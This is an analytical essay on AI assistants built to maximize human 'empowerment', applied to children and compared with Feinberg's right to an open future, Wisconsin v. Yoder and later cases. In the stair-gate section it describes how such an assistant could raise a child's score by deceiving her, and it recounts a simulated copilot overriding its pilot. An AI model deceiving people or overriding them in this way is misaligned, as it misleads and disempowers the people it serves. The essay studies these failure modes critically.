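# Children's developing agency and the right to an open future under AI that maximizes human empowerment

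## Empowerment, childhood and the right to an open future: the basic ideas

Some artificial intelligence researchers use "empowerment" to mean a measure of how much a person's possible actions can influence the future state of the world. They propose giving AI assistants an *empowerment objective*, which is to raise or protect people's empowerment instead of guessing what they want and getting it for them. This has a clear appeal for competent adults. For example, if a robot clears heavy boxes that block a corridor, a person can walk wherever she likes, and the robot doesn't have to predict where she is going.

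Children are a harder case. A two-year-old has little control over anything, and some of the control she could have would hurt her. Her *present control*, meaning what she can bring about now with her current abilities, may be a poor guide to her *eventual control*, meaning what she will be able to bring about as an adult. Other people also have authority over her, and much of what she will later be able to do depends on how they use it. In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced the term *right to an open future* for a child's claim against these people that important choices stay available until the child is an adult who can make them.

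Very little published work connects empowerment with the right to an open future. The formulas for empowerment contain no term for age, upbringing or parental authority, and Feinberg wrote decades before anyone had an AI assistant. We therefore mostly have to infer how an assistant that maximizes empowerment would treat a child, by applying the formulas to the child's situation.

### Control, counted in bits

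Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one quantity that could stand in for the many things living creatures pursue. A bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money, and in each case success brings more options. To count the options they borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. A communication channel has a capacity, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the received signal can carry about the sent one. In their use of the idea, a person's actions are the signal and the later condition of the world is what arrives at the other end:

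$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state of the world after the person carries them out. $I(A;S')$ is the mutual information between the two, which is how much an observer who sees only the result learns about what the person did. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions. The length of the sequence sets the *horizon*, which is how far into the future the measure extends.

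A child may open exactly one of four drawers, each holding a different toy. Anyone who sees which toy she gets knows which drawer she chose. When $k$ actions always lead to $k$ different outcomes, empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits, so the child has 2 bits. With a single drawer she would have none, since $\log_2 1 = 0$, and each doubling of the number of drawers adds one bit. If her brother locks one of the four drawers, her empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. It falls by the same amount if two drawers hold identical toys, because only different outcomes count. If someone shuffles the toys at random after she has chosen, she has 0 bits, however many drawers she can open.

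In their 2005 definition, Klyubin and colleagues ended the channel at the agent's own sensors, on the ground that control is of no use to an agent that can't perceive it. Later authors mostly end it at the state of the world, as the formula above does, because control over what an agent senses can include little control over the world. A mirror, for example, lets its owner change much of what she sees but almost nothing else.

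### Counting attainable goals

Because the formula takes a maximum, it describes what a person could do if she used her actions perfectly. A toddler who grabs at the nearest drawer and a ten-year-old who picks deliberately both get 2 bits. This is one of the complaints that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make against it. The other is that a channel capacity has no clear meaning in terms of goals, and being able to attain goals is a large part of what people mean by power. Their alternative, *goal-based power*, starts from the goals:

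$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

A goal $g$ is any condition of the world that the person might want, and $C_g$ is her discounted chance of attaining it. $C_g$ equals 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it equals its expected value one step later, multiplied by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a goal she is sure to reach in three steps has a $C_g$ of 0.73. The choice of factor matters a great deal for someone whose best options lie fifteen years off. The exponent $\zeta$, which Heitzig and Potham suggest setting at 2, gives more weight to goals she can reliably attain than to doubtful ones.

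For a person who can attain any one of $k$ goals immediately and with certainty, the formula again gives $\log_2 k$. The two measures can differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one person can choose between two sure outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses that have four different outcomes between them. Klyubin's measure gives both people 1 bit. Goal-based power gives the first person 1 bit and the second 0, because each of the second person's four goals has a one-half chance, the squares of these chances add up to 1, and $\log_2 1 = 0$. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, used this comparison to explain the exponent.

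The same calculation gives different values for the children at the chest. If we ignore the discount and count only the four toys as goals, a child who always opens the drawer she means to has 2 bits, one who succeeds nine times in ten has 1.70 bits, and one who succeeds half the time has 0.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that they think any measure of power should meet. Adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining should change nothing. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should count as a gain. Delaying everything equally should never reverse a comparison, and powers in two unconnected spheres of life should add up. They prove that only the logarithm of a sum of powers of $C_g$, with an exponent above 1, meets all their conditions, including a few technical ones. The condition that power may depend only on how attainable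 the goals are, and not on which goals they are, deserves more attention where children are concerned. It lets any goal stand in for any other that is equally attainable, so becoming a surgeon could count the same as owning nine smooth pebbles.

That indifference is deliberate. Most research on assistants has them infer what a person wants from what she does. Heitzig and Potham object that human goals change and that the same behavior can fit different goals. Their assistant, like one that uses Klyubin's measure, needs no belief about anyone's actual goals. Theirs does need a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would act if she had each of them, and a model of a child would be out of date within months.

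Heitzig and Potham ask how many options an assistant should offer someone who chooses wrongly more often as the number of options grows. The best number is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses what serves her goal. With $\zeta = 2$, a person whose $\beta$ is 2 gets about six options, and one whose $\beta$ is 1 gets about two. The rule matches what many parents do at an ice-cream counter, where they name fewer flavors to a younger child. An assistant that maximized Klyubin's measure would list every flavor.

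### How a measure became a proposal for assistants

Klyubin and colleagues had in mind creatures and robots that raise their own empowerment. Methods for a machine to raise someone else's came some years later. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, believed that theirs was the first to do this successfully with real users. They began with a simulation in which heavy blocks wall in a person at the center of a grid, and an assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know her destination. An assistant that inferred her goal from her movements succeeded every time when it had two candidates and one was right. She reached her goal in only 50% of trials when it treated every square as a candidate, and in 55% when the true goal was missing from a short list. It would push a block onto the square she wanted, and she would then stand beside it, giving no further clue. An assistant that raised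 her empowerment succeeded every time, though she took longer, averaging 4.8 steps compared with 2.57 with the goal-inferring assistant that had two candidates.

Du and colleagues then had people land a simulated spacecraft with an assistant sharing the controls. True empowerment takes too long to compute in such a setting, so they used a rough proxy, the spread of states the craft could end up in. Even so, users landed successfully more often.

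These results favor empowerment where nobody can list a person's goals in advance. This is usually true of children, since no parent can say what a six-year-old will want at thirty. But the person in the grid has fixed abilities, and nothing the assistant does can teach her anything or shape what she will want.

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a LessWrong essay, Jacob Cannell (2022) extended the idea from single tasks to advanced AI in general. He argued that because power is useful for nearly any goal, a safe AI need not learn human values in detail and "simply needs to empower us". One commenter, building on an objection by Charlie Steiner, said that an AI with this aim would have him gather resources and never spend them. He also asked how the formula would distinguish giving a person resources from brainwashing her into someone hungrier for power. Cannell conceded that long-range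 empowerment favors saving over spending, and suggested using learned human values for the short term. On brainwashing, he replied that for a very capable AI, producing the wealth itself would be more effective than remaking the person. That reply is weaker for a child, because someone will shape a child in any case.

The 2025 and 2026 papers by Heitzig and Potham extend the proposal from one user to whole populations, with formulas for adding up power across people and over time. Their assistant also maximizes only "softly". It favors higher-scoring actions without always taking the top one, because the measure will surely miss something that matters about power.

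No developer has announced that it trains a publicly available assistant on empowerment or on goal-based power. The 2026 paper is theoretical. It leaves for later work both testing with real people and developing algorithms that can compute the measure in large environments. The behavior of today's chatbots with children is therefore not evidence of how an empowerment objective would perform.

### Feinberg's classes of rights

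Feinberg arrived at the idea of a right to an open future by sorting moral rights according to who holds them. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) quotes his scheme at length, and *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) collects many of his examples.

| Class | Who holds the rights | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adult rights ("A-rights") | Autonomous adults only | Voting, drinking alcohol, choosing a religion |
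| Shared rights ("A-C-rights") | Adults and children alike | Freedom from physical assault |
| Dependency rights (a kind of "C-right") | Children, because they rely on adults for the necessities of life | Food, clothing, shelter, care, protection |
| Rights-in-trust (a kind of "C-right") | Children, for the sake of the adults they will become | Being able, later on, to walk where one likes or to choose a religion |

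The right to an open future is the sum of the rights-in-trust. Each corresponds to a right that the child will have as an adult and cannot use yet, but that others can violate in advance. Feinberg's example is a two-month-old who cannot yet walk down a public sidewalk. Someone who cut off the infant's legs would already have violated the right to do so. Millum thinks the example proves less than it seems to, because the attack also violates the right to bodily integrity, which children share with adults, and our horror may come from that violation.

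Rights-in-trust limit the rights of parents and give the state a duty to protect the child, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* explains. They may be negative, such as a right that forbids a parent to marry off a young daughter, or positive, such as a right that requires someone to provide an education.

Philosophers disagree about how much openness the right demands, and Millum distinguishes three readings. The weak reading requires adults to let a child develop the capacity to run her own life, which few philosophers would deny. The moderate reading adds a reasonable range of skills and options. The strong reading protects, as far as feasible, every option that an adult would be entitled to choose. Feinberg's own wording varies between the moderate and the strong. He writes in one place that "certain key options" must not be closed, and in another that education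 should send the child into adulthood "with as many open opportunities as possible".

Taken literally, the strong reading has odd results. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people it baptized as infants. Its leader offers to baptize a baby girl at home, for free and with no obligation to attend anything, and her father declines. He has permanently closed an option for her, yet it is hard to believe that he has violated her rights. Millum finds the moderate reading more plausible, but he objects that it needs some other standard to identify the key options, and that once philosophers have found that standard, the phrase "open future" adds nothing.

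### A quantity to raise and a claim that constrains

Feinberg's trustee and Heitzig and Potham's assistant both look after a person's options without picking one for her, and both can act before anyone knows what she wants. They are even more alike on the strong reading, since providing "as many open opportunities as possible" very nearly means maximizing goal-based power. The philosophers Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro objected to that reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, partly because there may be no determinate way to count a future adult's options. Goal-based power is a way to count them. It also softens the objection that a child loses nothing of note by failing to learn every instrument in the orchestra, because it uses a logarithm. A second sure option adds one bit, while a seventeenth adds less than a tenth of a bit.

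The count, however, depends on how the goals are listed. Suppose a medical treatment would leave a girl unable to have children but open two careers that are now closed to her. If the list counts each career and having children as separate goals, and she is now certain to be able to attain seven careers and have children as an adult, the treatment takes her from eight goals to nine, or from 3 bits to 3.17. It therefore scores higher under the objective than no treatment. But if each goal combines a career with either having or not having children, she has fourteen goals without the treatment, worth 3.81 bits, and nine with it, all without children, worth 3.17. The treatment now scores lower, although nothing about the girl or the treatment has changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the general danger, noting that faults could arise from the choice of possible goals and from how finely the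 model divides the world.

A right-in-trust does not depend on this calculation. If the girl has a right that others leave her able to have children, two more careers do not make up for losing that ability. Only a very strong justification, such as saving her life, could excuse the treatment. The main difference between the ideas is that an empowerment objective permits any exchange that raises the total, while a right limits what others may do to the person who holds it, even when they could do a little more good by ignoring it. A right is also a claim against somebody. A flood that closes a school and a father who takes his daughter out of it may reduce her empowerment by the same number of bits, but only the father can violate her rights.

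Engineers can narrow the gap by having a system pursue some other aim and treat human power as a constraint, an option Heitzig and Potham mention. For example, the system could be required never to let the long-term total of human power fall below its starting level. This rule would forbid an assistant to leave people with less power overall, but it would still allow the girl's treatment under the first list, because the total can hold steady while a particular option is lost. To get what Feinberg describes, someone would have to write each protected option into the rule, and would then face Millum's question of which options belong there.

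An assistant with an empowerment objective faces three questions when it deals with a child. One is whether to serve her present control or her future control when it cannot serve both. The objective's horizon and discount factor determine the answer, even if whoever set them was not thinking of children.

The ideas also differ in which options count. Goal-based power weighs all goals equally, and the strong reading of Feinberg comes close to doing so. The moderate reading protects only important options but gives no way to recognize them.

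The last question is who decides. An adult can waive a right or turn down an assistant's help, but a small child's choice to do either isn't binding, so someone else must decide for her. On one theory of rights described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a representative chooses as the child would if she were able. The entry calls it "impossibly hard" to know what someone would choose if she has never been capable of choosing. An empowerment objective avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what she would choose. Instead, the decision is made by whoever wrote the list of goals and set the discount factor, who is unlikely to be the child's parent.

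## A gate on the stairs: control now against control later

A gate at the top of the stairs takes options away from a toddler, who could otherwise go down to the kitchen. In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, a critic of Jacob Cannell's proposal gave stair fences as an example of the many restrictions people accept for the sake of safety, along with limits on selling dangerous drugs and sockets that hide their live wires. The critic argued that removing all such restrictions would probably make the world much worse. Cannell replied that these restrictions are themselves empowering, because death, disability and addiction take away far more control than a fence does.

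The critic objected that this answer assumes the AI models how people make mistakes. A perfectly rational person would not fall down the stairs, so the gate would only restrict her. The critic considered modeling human mistakes an ill-posed problem that contains most of the difficulty of aligning an AI with human values. Cannell denied that the AI needs such a model. He said that a child doesn't understand what the gate is for, and that measuring her empowerment by her own limited picture of the world would be a mistake. In his view, the AI should use its own, better picture and put up the gate wherever it expects the gate to prevent death or disability.

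### Whose picture of the world

Taken literally, Klyubin's formula supports the critic, because it assumes that the child uses her actions perfectly. If the stairs are open, she can choose to stay off them and still do everything she could do behind a gate. Her empowerment is therefore at least as high without the gate, however dangerous the stairs are and however much the AI knows about falling, unless she could fall down them by accident. A child running along the landing may tumble down the stairs without choosing to go near them, and a gate can raise her empowerment by making the result of running more predictable. It can't do so for the child Cannell describes, who walks onto the stairs on purpose because she doesn't know that she could get hurt.

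To justify a gate for that child, the assistant has to predict that she will use the stairs badly and then measure how much control she would have left afterward. This requires a model of human error, but a crude one is enough for falls. The problem that worried the critic is worst when an AI tries to learn what people want by watching them, because an odd action could be either a mistake or a sign of an unusual wish. The assistant doesn't have to tell these apart to predict falls, since accident records can give a rate for children her age regardless of what each child wanted.

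Other choices are less clear. An eight-year-old who gives up the violin may be making a mistake, or she may dislike the violin. Cannell's assistant wouldn't need to find out which. It would compare the control she can expect to have later with and without the violin, and treat quitting as a mistake if it would leave her with less. Anyone who doubts that control is the right standard for a child's mistakes will think the critic's problem remains.

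In the 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's proposal, the assistant estimates a person's chance of reaching each goal twice. The first estimate is meant to reflect her own view, and the assistant uses it to predict what she will do. It is based on her beliefs about how other people behave, which may be wrong, and on the assumption that she expects the assistant to do the worst its promises allow. The assistant then assumes that she acts on this estimate imperfectly, sometimes following habit and sometimes choosing better-looking actions more often than worse ones. The second estimate is the assistant's own view of how likely she is to succeed if she behaves as predicted, and only this one counts toward her power.

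This is close to what Cannell needed. A toddler may be sure that she can walk down to her teddy bear. The assistant predicts that she will set off, estimates an 80% chance that she will arrive unhurt, and uses its own lower estimate to calculate her power. The fit is imperfect because, in the main version of these formulas, the person's estimate can be wrong about other people but uses the same physics as the assistant's. A child who doesn't understand what stairs do therefore has to be modeled as acting from habit or choosing unreliably. The 2026 version is more flexible because it takes the whole model of human behavior as an input, so a developer could supply one in which toddlers misjudge stairs.

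Scoring a child's power by her own beliefs would have a worse fault than ignoring danger, because it would give the assistant an incentive to deceive her. If she believes that a lever opens a door, she counts as having more options whether or not the lever is connected to anything, so the assistant could raise her score by telling her so. Using the assistant's estimate removes that incentive, but not every incentive to deceive. If a story about a monster on the stairs keeps a toddler off them as well as a gate would, the score gives the assistant no reason to prefer the gate. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the related risk that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. They suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others' behavior and what the assistant predicts.

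Whoever builds the behavior model also has a good deal of influence over the result. If the model assumes toddlers are clumsier than they are, the assistant gates every step in the house, and if it assumes they are more capable, the assistant leaves the stairs open. Heitzig and Potham identify this model as a likely source of "wishful thinking", where a convenient but inaccurate assumption makes a policy look more empowering than it is.

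### How far ahead the assistant looks

Even with a perfect model of the child, the assistant accounts for the harm of a fall only if it plans far enough ahead. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tested how much the planning distance matters. In small grid worlds, they trained a helper to increase the choice of another agent, the leader. They measured choice as the number or variety of situations the leader could be in after a certain number of steps. In one layout, an apple lies at the end of a narrow corridor. The leader can fetch it without help, and the helper can affect the result only by getting in the way.

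With a short horizon and a discount factor of 0.7, the helper stayed at the mouth of the corridor. A corridor offers few next moves, so by this measure the helper was keeping the leader out of a place with little choice. With a horizon of twelve steps and the same discount factor, the helper moved to a distant square and left the way clear. Twelve steps is as good as an unlimited horizon in so small a grid, and an agent loses little by entering a corridor it can leave again within the horizon. In each setting, all ten runs gave the same result.

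The horizon sets how far ahead each measurement of choice extends, while the discount factor sets how much later measurements count. The helper that blocked the corridor gave real weight to the leader's later choice, but it measured choice at each later moment over only the next few steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend making both settings large. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* likewise describes the experiment as a case of an assistant that tried to save the leader from a poor choice because it could not look far enough ahead.

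A longer horizon did not solve the problem for every method, however. In the same corridor, the researchers also tested the assistant developed by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues. It kept clear at horizons of one and two steps but blocked the way at every longer horizon they tried, up to twelve. They suspect that its rough proxy for empowerment mixed the helper's own options with the leader's.

Looking further ahead can make an assistant more permissive or more protective, depending on the situation. It removed the reason to block the corridor, where nothing could hurt the leader. With a staircase, it gives the assistant a reason to block the way, because a fall could injure the child in a way that lasts into adulthood.

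The measure used in the corridor would have another weakness on real stairs. It counts the variety of places where the leader may end up, including variety that comes from chance. This makes no difference in a grid where every move succeeds. But a toddler who might fall has more varied futures than one who can't, so she would score higher on the measure.

Looking far ahead also takes a lot of computing. When Franzmeyer and colleagues moved to larger test worlds, they measured choice only one step ahead because longer forecasts were too demanding. This worked well. In a game of tag, helpers that looked one step ahead protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. One step is enough when having more options at the next move goes with doing better later. For a toddler at the top of the stairs, the next move with the most options may be the one that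 harms her most, and much of that harm would come fifteen years later. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) later extended empowerment-based assistance to much more complex settings. It uses a discounted form of the measure, so somebody still has to choose how much less the distant future counts.

Stephen Zhao, who commented on Cannell's essay, argued that no fixed cutoff on how far ahead the assistant looks is right. Too short a cutoff makes the assistant myopic, and too long a one makes it keep a person hoarding money forever. Any particular number of years also creates odd cases just before and after it, and Zhao doubted that a cutoff that adjusts itself would be easy to build. His evidence came from Du and colleagues' simulated spacecraft. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing would limit where the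 craft could go next. Cannell answered that hovering is best only over a short horizon. An assistant that looked far enough ahead would land, he argued, because fuel is limited and the pilot has years of life to live on the ground.

For a child, the equivalent of hoarding is a childhood spent entirely on preparation, which leaves out whatever value childhood has of its own. For adults, Cannell suggested matching the assistant's discount rate to the human's, though he warned that going too far with this would make the assistant's aims diverge from what people want in the long run. It isn't obvious how to apply this to a two-year-old. Judging by how briefly she will wait for a biscuit, she discounts the future so steeply that an assistant using her rate would open every safety gate in the house. If the assistant uses her parents' rate instead, the weight it gives her future depends on how patient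 they are.

### The price of one bit

A worked example shows how much the rate can matter. Suppose that without a gate a toddler has 3 bits of control now, enough for eight different outcomes, and runs a 20% risk of an injury that will leave her with 4 bits as an adult instead of 10. With a gate she has 2 bits now and is sure of 10 later. The numbers are invented, and the risk is much higher than that of most staircases. Let the later period have weight $w$, where a weight of 1 means that it counts as much as the present one. Without the gate her expected adult control is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8$ bits, so a plain weighted sum gives:

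$$\text{no gate: } 3 + 8.8w \qquad\qquad \text{gate: } 2 + 10w$$

The gate costs one bit now and saves an expected 1.2 bits later. It scores higher when $w$ is above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83.

If adulthood is fifteen years away, a yearly discount factor of 0.99 gives a weight of $0.99^{15}$, or 0.86, and the assistant puts up the gate. A factor of 0.98 gives 0.74, and the assistant leaves the stairs open. A developer could easily choose one factor over the other while thinking about warehouse robots, or because training ran more smoothly with it.

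Feinberg's view has no counterpart to this number, because a right held in trust for a future adult doesn't shrink by 1% or 2% for each year she has to wait. But every house contains some danger to somebody's future, and a parent can't work out from a right against injury how small a risk is small enough.

Heitzig and Potham don't use a plain sum. Their derivation leaves three ways of combining power over time, and a plain weighted sum is one of them. They choose another because they want the assistant to reduce inequality between periods, so that people are not powerful at one time and helpless at another. Their formula has separate settings for aversion to inequality between people, aversion to inequality between periods, and aversion to uncertainty. With one person and all three set at 1, the assistant maximizes:

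$$L = -\log_2\, \mathbb{E} \sum_{t} w_t\, 2^{-I_t}$$

Here $I_t$ is the person's power in period $t$, $w_t$ is the weight of that period, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen. Because of the minus sign, maximizing $L$ minimizes the expected weighted sum of $2^{-I_t}$. The term $2^{-I_t}$ is a kind of penalty for powerlessness. It is 1 for a person with 0 bits of power, and it halves with each bit she gains.

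For the toddler, the present penalty is $2^{-3} = 0.125$ without the gate and $2^{-2} = 0.25$ with it. The expected adult penalty is about 0.0133 without the gate and 0.0010 with it. So the gate adds 0.125 to the penalty now and removes only about 0.0123 later. The later period would need more than ten times the weight of the present one for the gate to lower the total penalty, and with a weight of 1 or less the stairs always stay open. The result is different if the injury leaves her with nothing.

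| How the periods are combined | Injury leaves 4 bits | Injury leaves 0 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | Gate if $w$ is above 0.83 | Gate if $w$ is above 0.50 |
| Smoothed formula, all settings at 1 | Gate if $w$ is above 10.2 | Gate if $w$ is above 0.63 |

Smoothing protects the period with the least empowerment, which in an ordinary life is childhood. A drop from 10 bits to 4 removes more than 98% of an adult's 1,024 possible outcomes, but in the formula's terms an adult with 4 bits is still better off than a toddler with 3. With equal weights, the assistant would leave the stairs open even if the injury were certain. It would put up the gate only if the injury left the child with less than about 0.7 bits as an adult, which is less than a free choice between two things. The aversion to inequality between periods would have to fall from 1 to about 0.06 before the assistant put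 up the gate at equal weights.

Zero is also the lowest score the 2026 version allows. Heitzig and Potham require that at least one possible goal holds in every state of the world, so no one's power can fall below 0 bits. At equal weights, the assistant would therefore accept up to a 12.5% chance of the worst outcome it can record to give a toddler one more bit of power.

These results seem absurd, partly because the calculation gives childhood and adulthood one term each, as though they lasted equally long. Heitzig and Potham's sum runs over every future time step. Suppose the gate would stay up for two years and sixty years of adulthood begin fifteen years from now. If we ignore the years in between, adulthood has 19.6 times the weight of the gated years with a yearly discount factor of 0.99, 13.1 times with 0.98, and 9.0 times with 0.97. Under the smoothed formula, the assistant puts up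 the gate if this ratio is above 10.2, so it now does so with a factor of 0.99 or 0.98 but leaves the stairs open with 0.97. Under the plain sum, it puts up the gate with any factor above about 0.89.

Counting the years makes both rules more sensible, but the smoothed one still gives far more weight to the toddler's bit. With a factor of 0.99, an assistant using the plain sum would take the gate down only once the risk of the 4-bit injury fell below about 0.9%, while one using the smoothed formula would take it down once the risk fell below about 10%.

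### A future that counts twice

This arithmetic treats the toddler's 2 or 3 bits as her present control, meaning what she can bring about at once. Her goal-based power also includes goals she could attain much later, discounted for the wait. The future therefore enters the calculation twice, through the discount factor inside each person's power and through the factor the assistant applies when it adds up power over time.

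The inner factor alone can determine whether the gate raises the toddler's power today. Suppose that she could attain eight goals at once without the gate, or four with it. As an adult, she could attain any of 1,024 other goals if uninjured, but only 16 of them if injured. With a yearly inner factor of 0.99, an adult goal that she is sure to attain is discounted to 0.86. Goal-based power with an exponent of 2 squares this, so the goal adds 0.74 to the sum. Her power today is then 9.57 bits with the gate and 8.96 without it. The gate raises her power today as well as later, so there is no trade-off. With an inner factor of 0.8, the adult goals add little to the sum, and her power today is 2.40 bits with the gate and 3.14 without it. Her power today is the same with or without the gate when the inner factor is about 0.86.

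A developer who wanted to give childhood more room might therefore lower the outer factor, only to find that the assistant still put up the gate. Heitzig and Potham justify the two factors differently. The inner one is below 1 because a goal can become irrelevant before a person attains it. This is certainly true of a toddler's goals, most of which are short-lived, but it is a weaker reason to discount the options of the adult she will become, who will have new goals. The outer factor rests on an assumption they call impatience, which is that moving power to an earlier time always improves a life's total. Economists often assume something similar about consumption. Applied to one child, impatience means that a year of control in adulthood counts for less than a year of control at age two, simply because it comes later.

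The standard formula also uses the same outer factor for everyone, regardless of age. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes an alternative, in which the assistant first works out each person's power over her lifetime and then combines the results across people. Each person could then have her own factor, perhaps based partly on her life expectancy. A child with eighty years ahead of her would presumably get a higher factor than a woman of ninety, which would strengthen the case for the gate. Heitzig and Potham prefer to combine across people first, as the standard formula does, partly because this gives a measure of how much power everyone has at a given moment, which helps in comparing generations.

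### Handing over the means of harm

Heitzig and Potham hypothesize, without formal analysis, that their assistant would weigh the temporary power a person gains from having the means to harm herself against the power she would lose by using them. They expect it to hand over the means only if it believes that she will most probably not harm herself. An open staircase is such a means for a toddler.

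The worked example shows that the prediction depends on the settings. If the assistant looks ahead through many years of adulthood with a high discount factor, it behaves as predicted. If it gives childhood and adulthood equal weight and smooths between them, it can let a child who is certain to fall use the stairs. The prediction is most reliable when the harm would leave a person with almost no power, because smoothing then favors prevention. It is least reliable for injuries that leave someone with a narrower but still varied life, such as a permanent limp or a damaged hand, which parents also put up gates to prevent.

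The assistant might also look for something between a gate and an open staircase. Heitzig and Potham show that their assistant would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. In their model, a person orders one of two things and gives the wrong order, or the wrong confirmation, at some fixed rate. If she errs 10% of the time and her yearly discount is replaced by a factor of 0.99 for each exchange, the assistant asks her to confirm once. By the same formula, it asks twice if she errs 30% of the time, but only once if she errs 48% of the time, because her confirmations, like her orders, are then nearly random. A gate with a stiff latch works a little like this, because a four-year-old has to keep trying for several seconds to get through.

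Asking again protects against unintended choices, but the toddler on the landing wants to go down the stairs and will say so as often as anyone asks. Whether her answer should count depends on her competence to decide, and the formula represents that competence only through its predictions of what she will do and what will happen to her.

For the same reason, the objective doesn't set an age for removing the gate. The assistant would remove it when the predicted risk fell far enough. But children learn to control things partly by acting on them, and a toddler who never uses stairs will still climb them poorly at four. If the behavior model predicts that her clumsiness will pass with age, regardless of practice, the assistant will keep the gate shut while it waits for her to improve, and the lack of practice will delay her improvement.

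## Wisconsin v. Yoder: how much schooling keeps a child's future open

Schooling is harder to judge than a stair gate, which prevents an injury everyone recognizes, because people disagree about which kind of life leaves a child more to choose from. The best-known American dispute about this began in Green County, Wisconsin, where state law required parents to send their children to a public or private school until age 16. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy were Amish, members of a Christian group that lives in farming communities apart from modern society. They took their children out of school after the eighth grade. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were 15, and Vernon Yutzy was 14. A local court convicted the three fathers and fined them $5 each, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed the convictions, the state appealed,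 and in 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*.

### What the justices disagreed about

The Amish parents accepted elementary school because children needed to read the Bible, keep a farm's accounts and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it encouraged competition and worldly success, and took children away from home in the years when they would otherwise learn Amish work and prepare to join the church.

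Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, accepted both of the state's reasons for compulsory schooling: citizens need education to take part in politics and to support themselves. But the Amish already supported themselves and obeyed the law, and he thought one or two more years of school would add little. He wrote that those years might be necessary to prepare a child for modern life as most people live it, but much less so for life in a separate farming community. Wisconsin answered that some Amish children leave and would be poorly equipped when they did. Burger called this speculative and saw no evidence that people who left, with their farm training and habits of hard work, became a burden on anyone.

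Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, points out that Justice Byron White voted with the majority but found the case much closer. White wrote that many Amish children left the community when they came of age, and that some might want to be nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers or historians. He thought the state could legitimately try to give them an alternative to the life they had grown up in. He sided with the parents because eight years of school had already achieved most of what the state wanted.

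Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the majority had weighed the parents' interests against the state's but left out the children, whose future was at stake. Frieda Yoder had testified that she opposed high school because of her own religious beliefs, so Douglas agreed with the result for her father. Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller had not testified, and Douglas wanted a court to hear them before it exempted their fathers. He reasoned that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with Amish tradition to do it. Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents and had never argued that they kept their children out of school against the children's wishes.

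### What courts have built on the case

Several federal courts later treated *Yoder* as an exception only for the Amish. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court read it much more broadly. Muslim and Christian parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, wanted to excuse their elementary-school children from lessons that used storybooks about same-sex marriage and gender identity. The school board had allowed this at first and then stopped. The justices ruled six to three that the parents were entitled to advance notice and to opt their children out while their lawsuit continued.

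Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that *Yoder* states a general principle. Schooling burdens parents' religious freedom if it substantially interferes with a child's religious development, or if it poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. The government must then show that its policy serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly tailored, even if the policy treats every family alike. The 1972 majority had said that few other groups could make as convincing a case as the Amish, but Alito took this to apply only to parents who want to withdraw their children from all conventional schooling, so parents who object to particular lessons have less to prove.

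Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that Wisconsin lost *Yoder* because it forced Amish parents to do something their religion forbade, sending their children away at the age when they must learn the skills of an Amish farmer or housewife. In her view, contact with contrary ideas would not have been enough for the parents to win. In Alito's reading, high school threatened Vernon Yutzy's beliefs, while in Sotomayor's it took up the time he needed for his training.

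Courts have since had to decide whether the principle applies beyond lessons. Amish parents and schools in New York, some facing fines totaling $118,000, argued that it exempts them from the state's vaccination rules for schoolchildren. New York's health commissioner replied that *Yoder* does not cover laws that protect public health (Education Week, 2025). In December 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*. The Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions, according to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review's online forum.

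In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the Second Circuit again ruled for the state. The parents had argued that they bore a heavier burden than the parents in Maryland, because a family can answer a lesson at home but can't undo a vaccination. The judges held that the weight of the burden didn't matter because it was a different kind of burden. A vaccination rule doesn't regulate what children learn or take over the parents' part in forming their children's faith. Another federal appeals court had already reached the same conclusion about West Virginia's law. Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the New York families were back before the Supreme Court by October.

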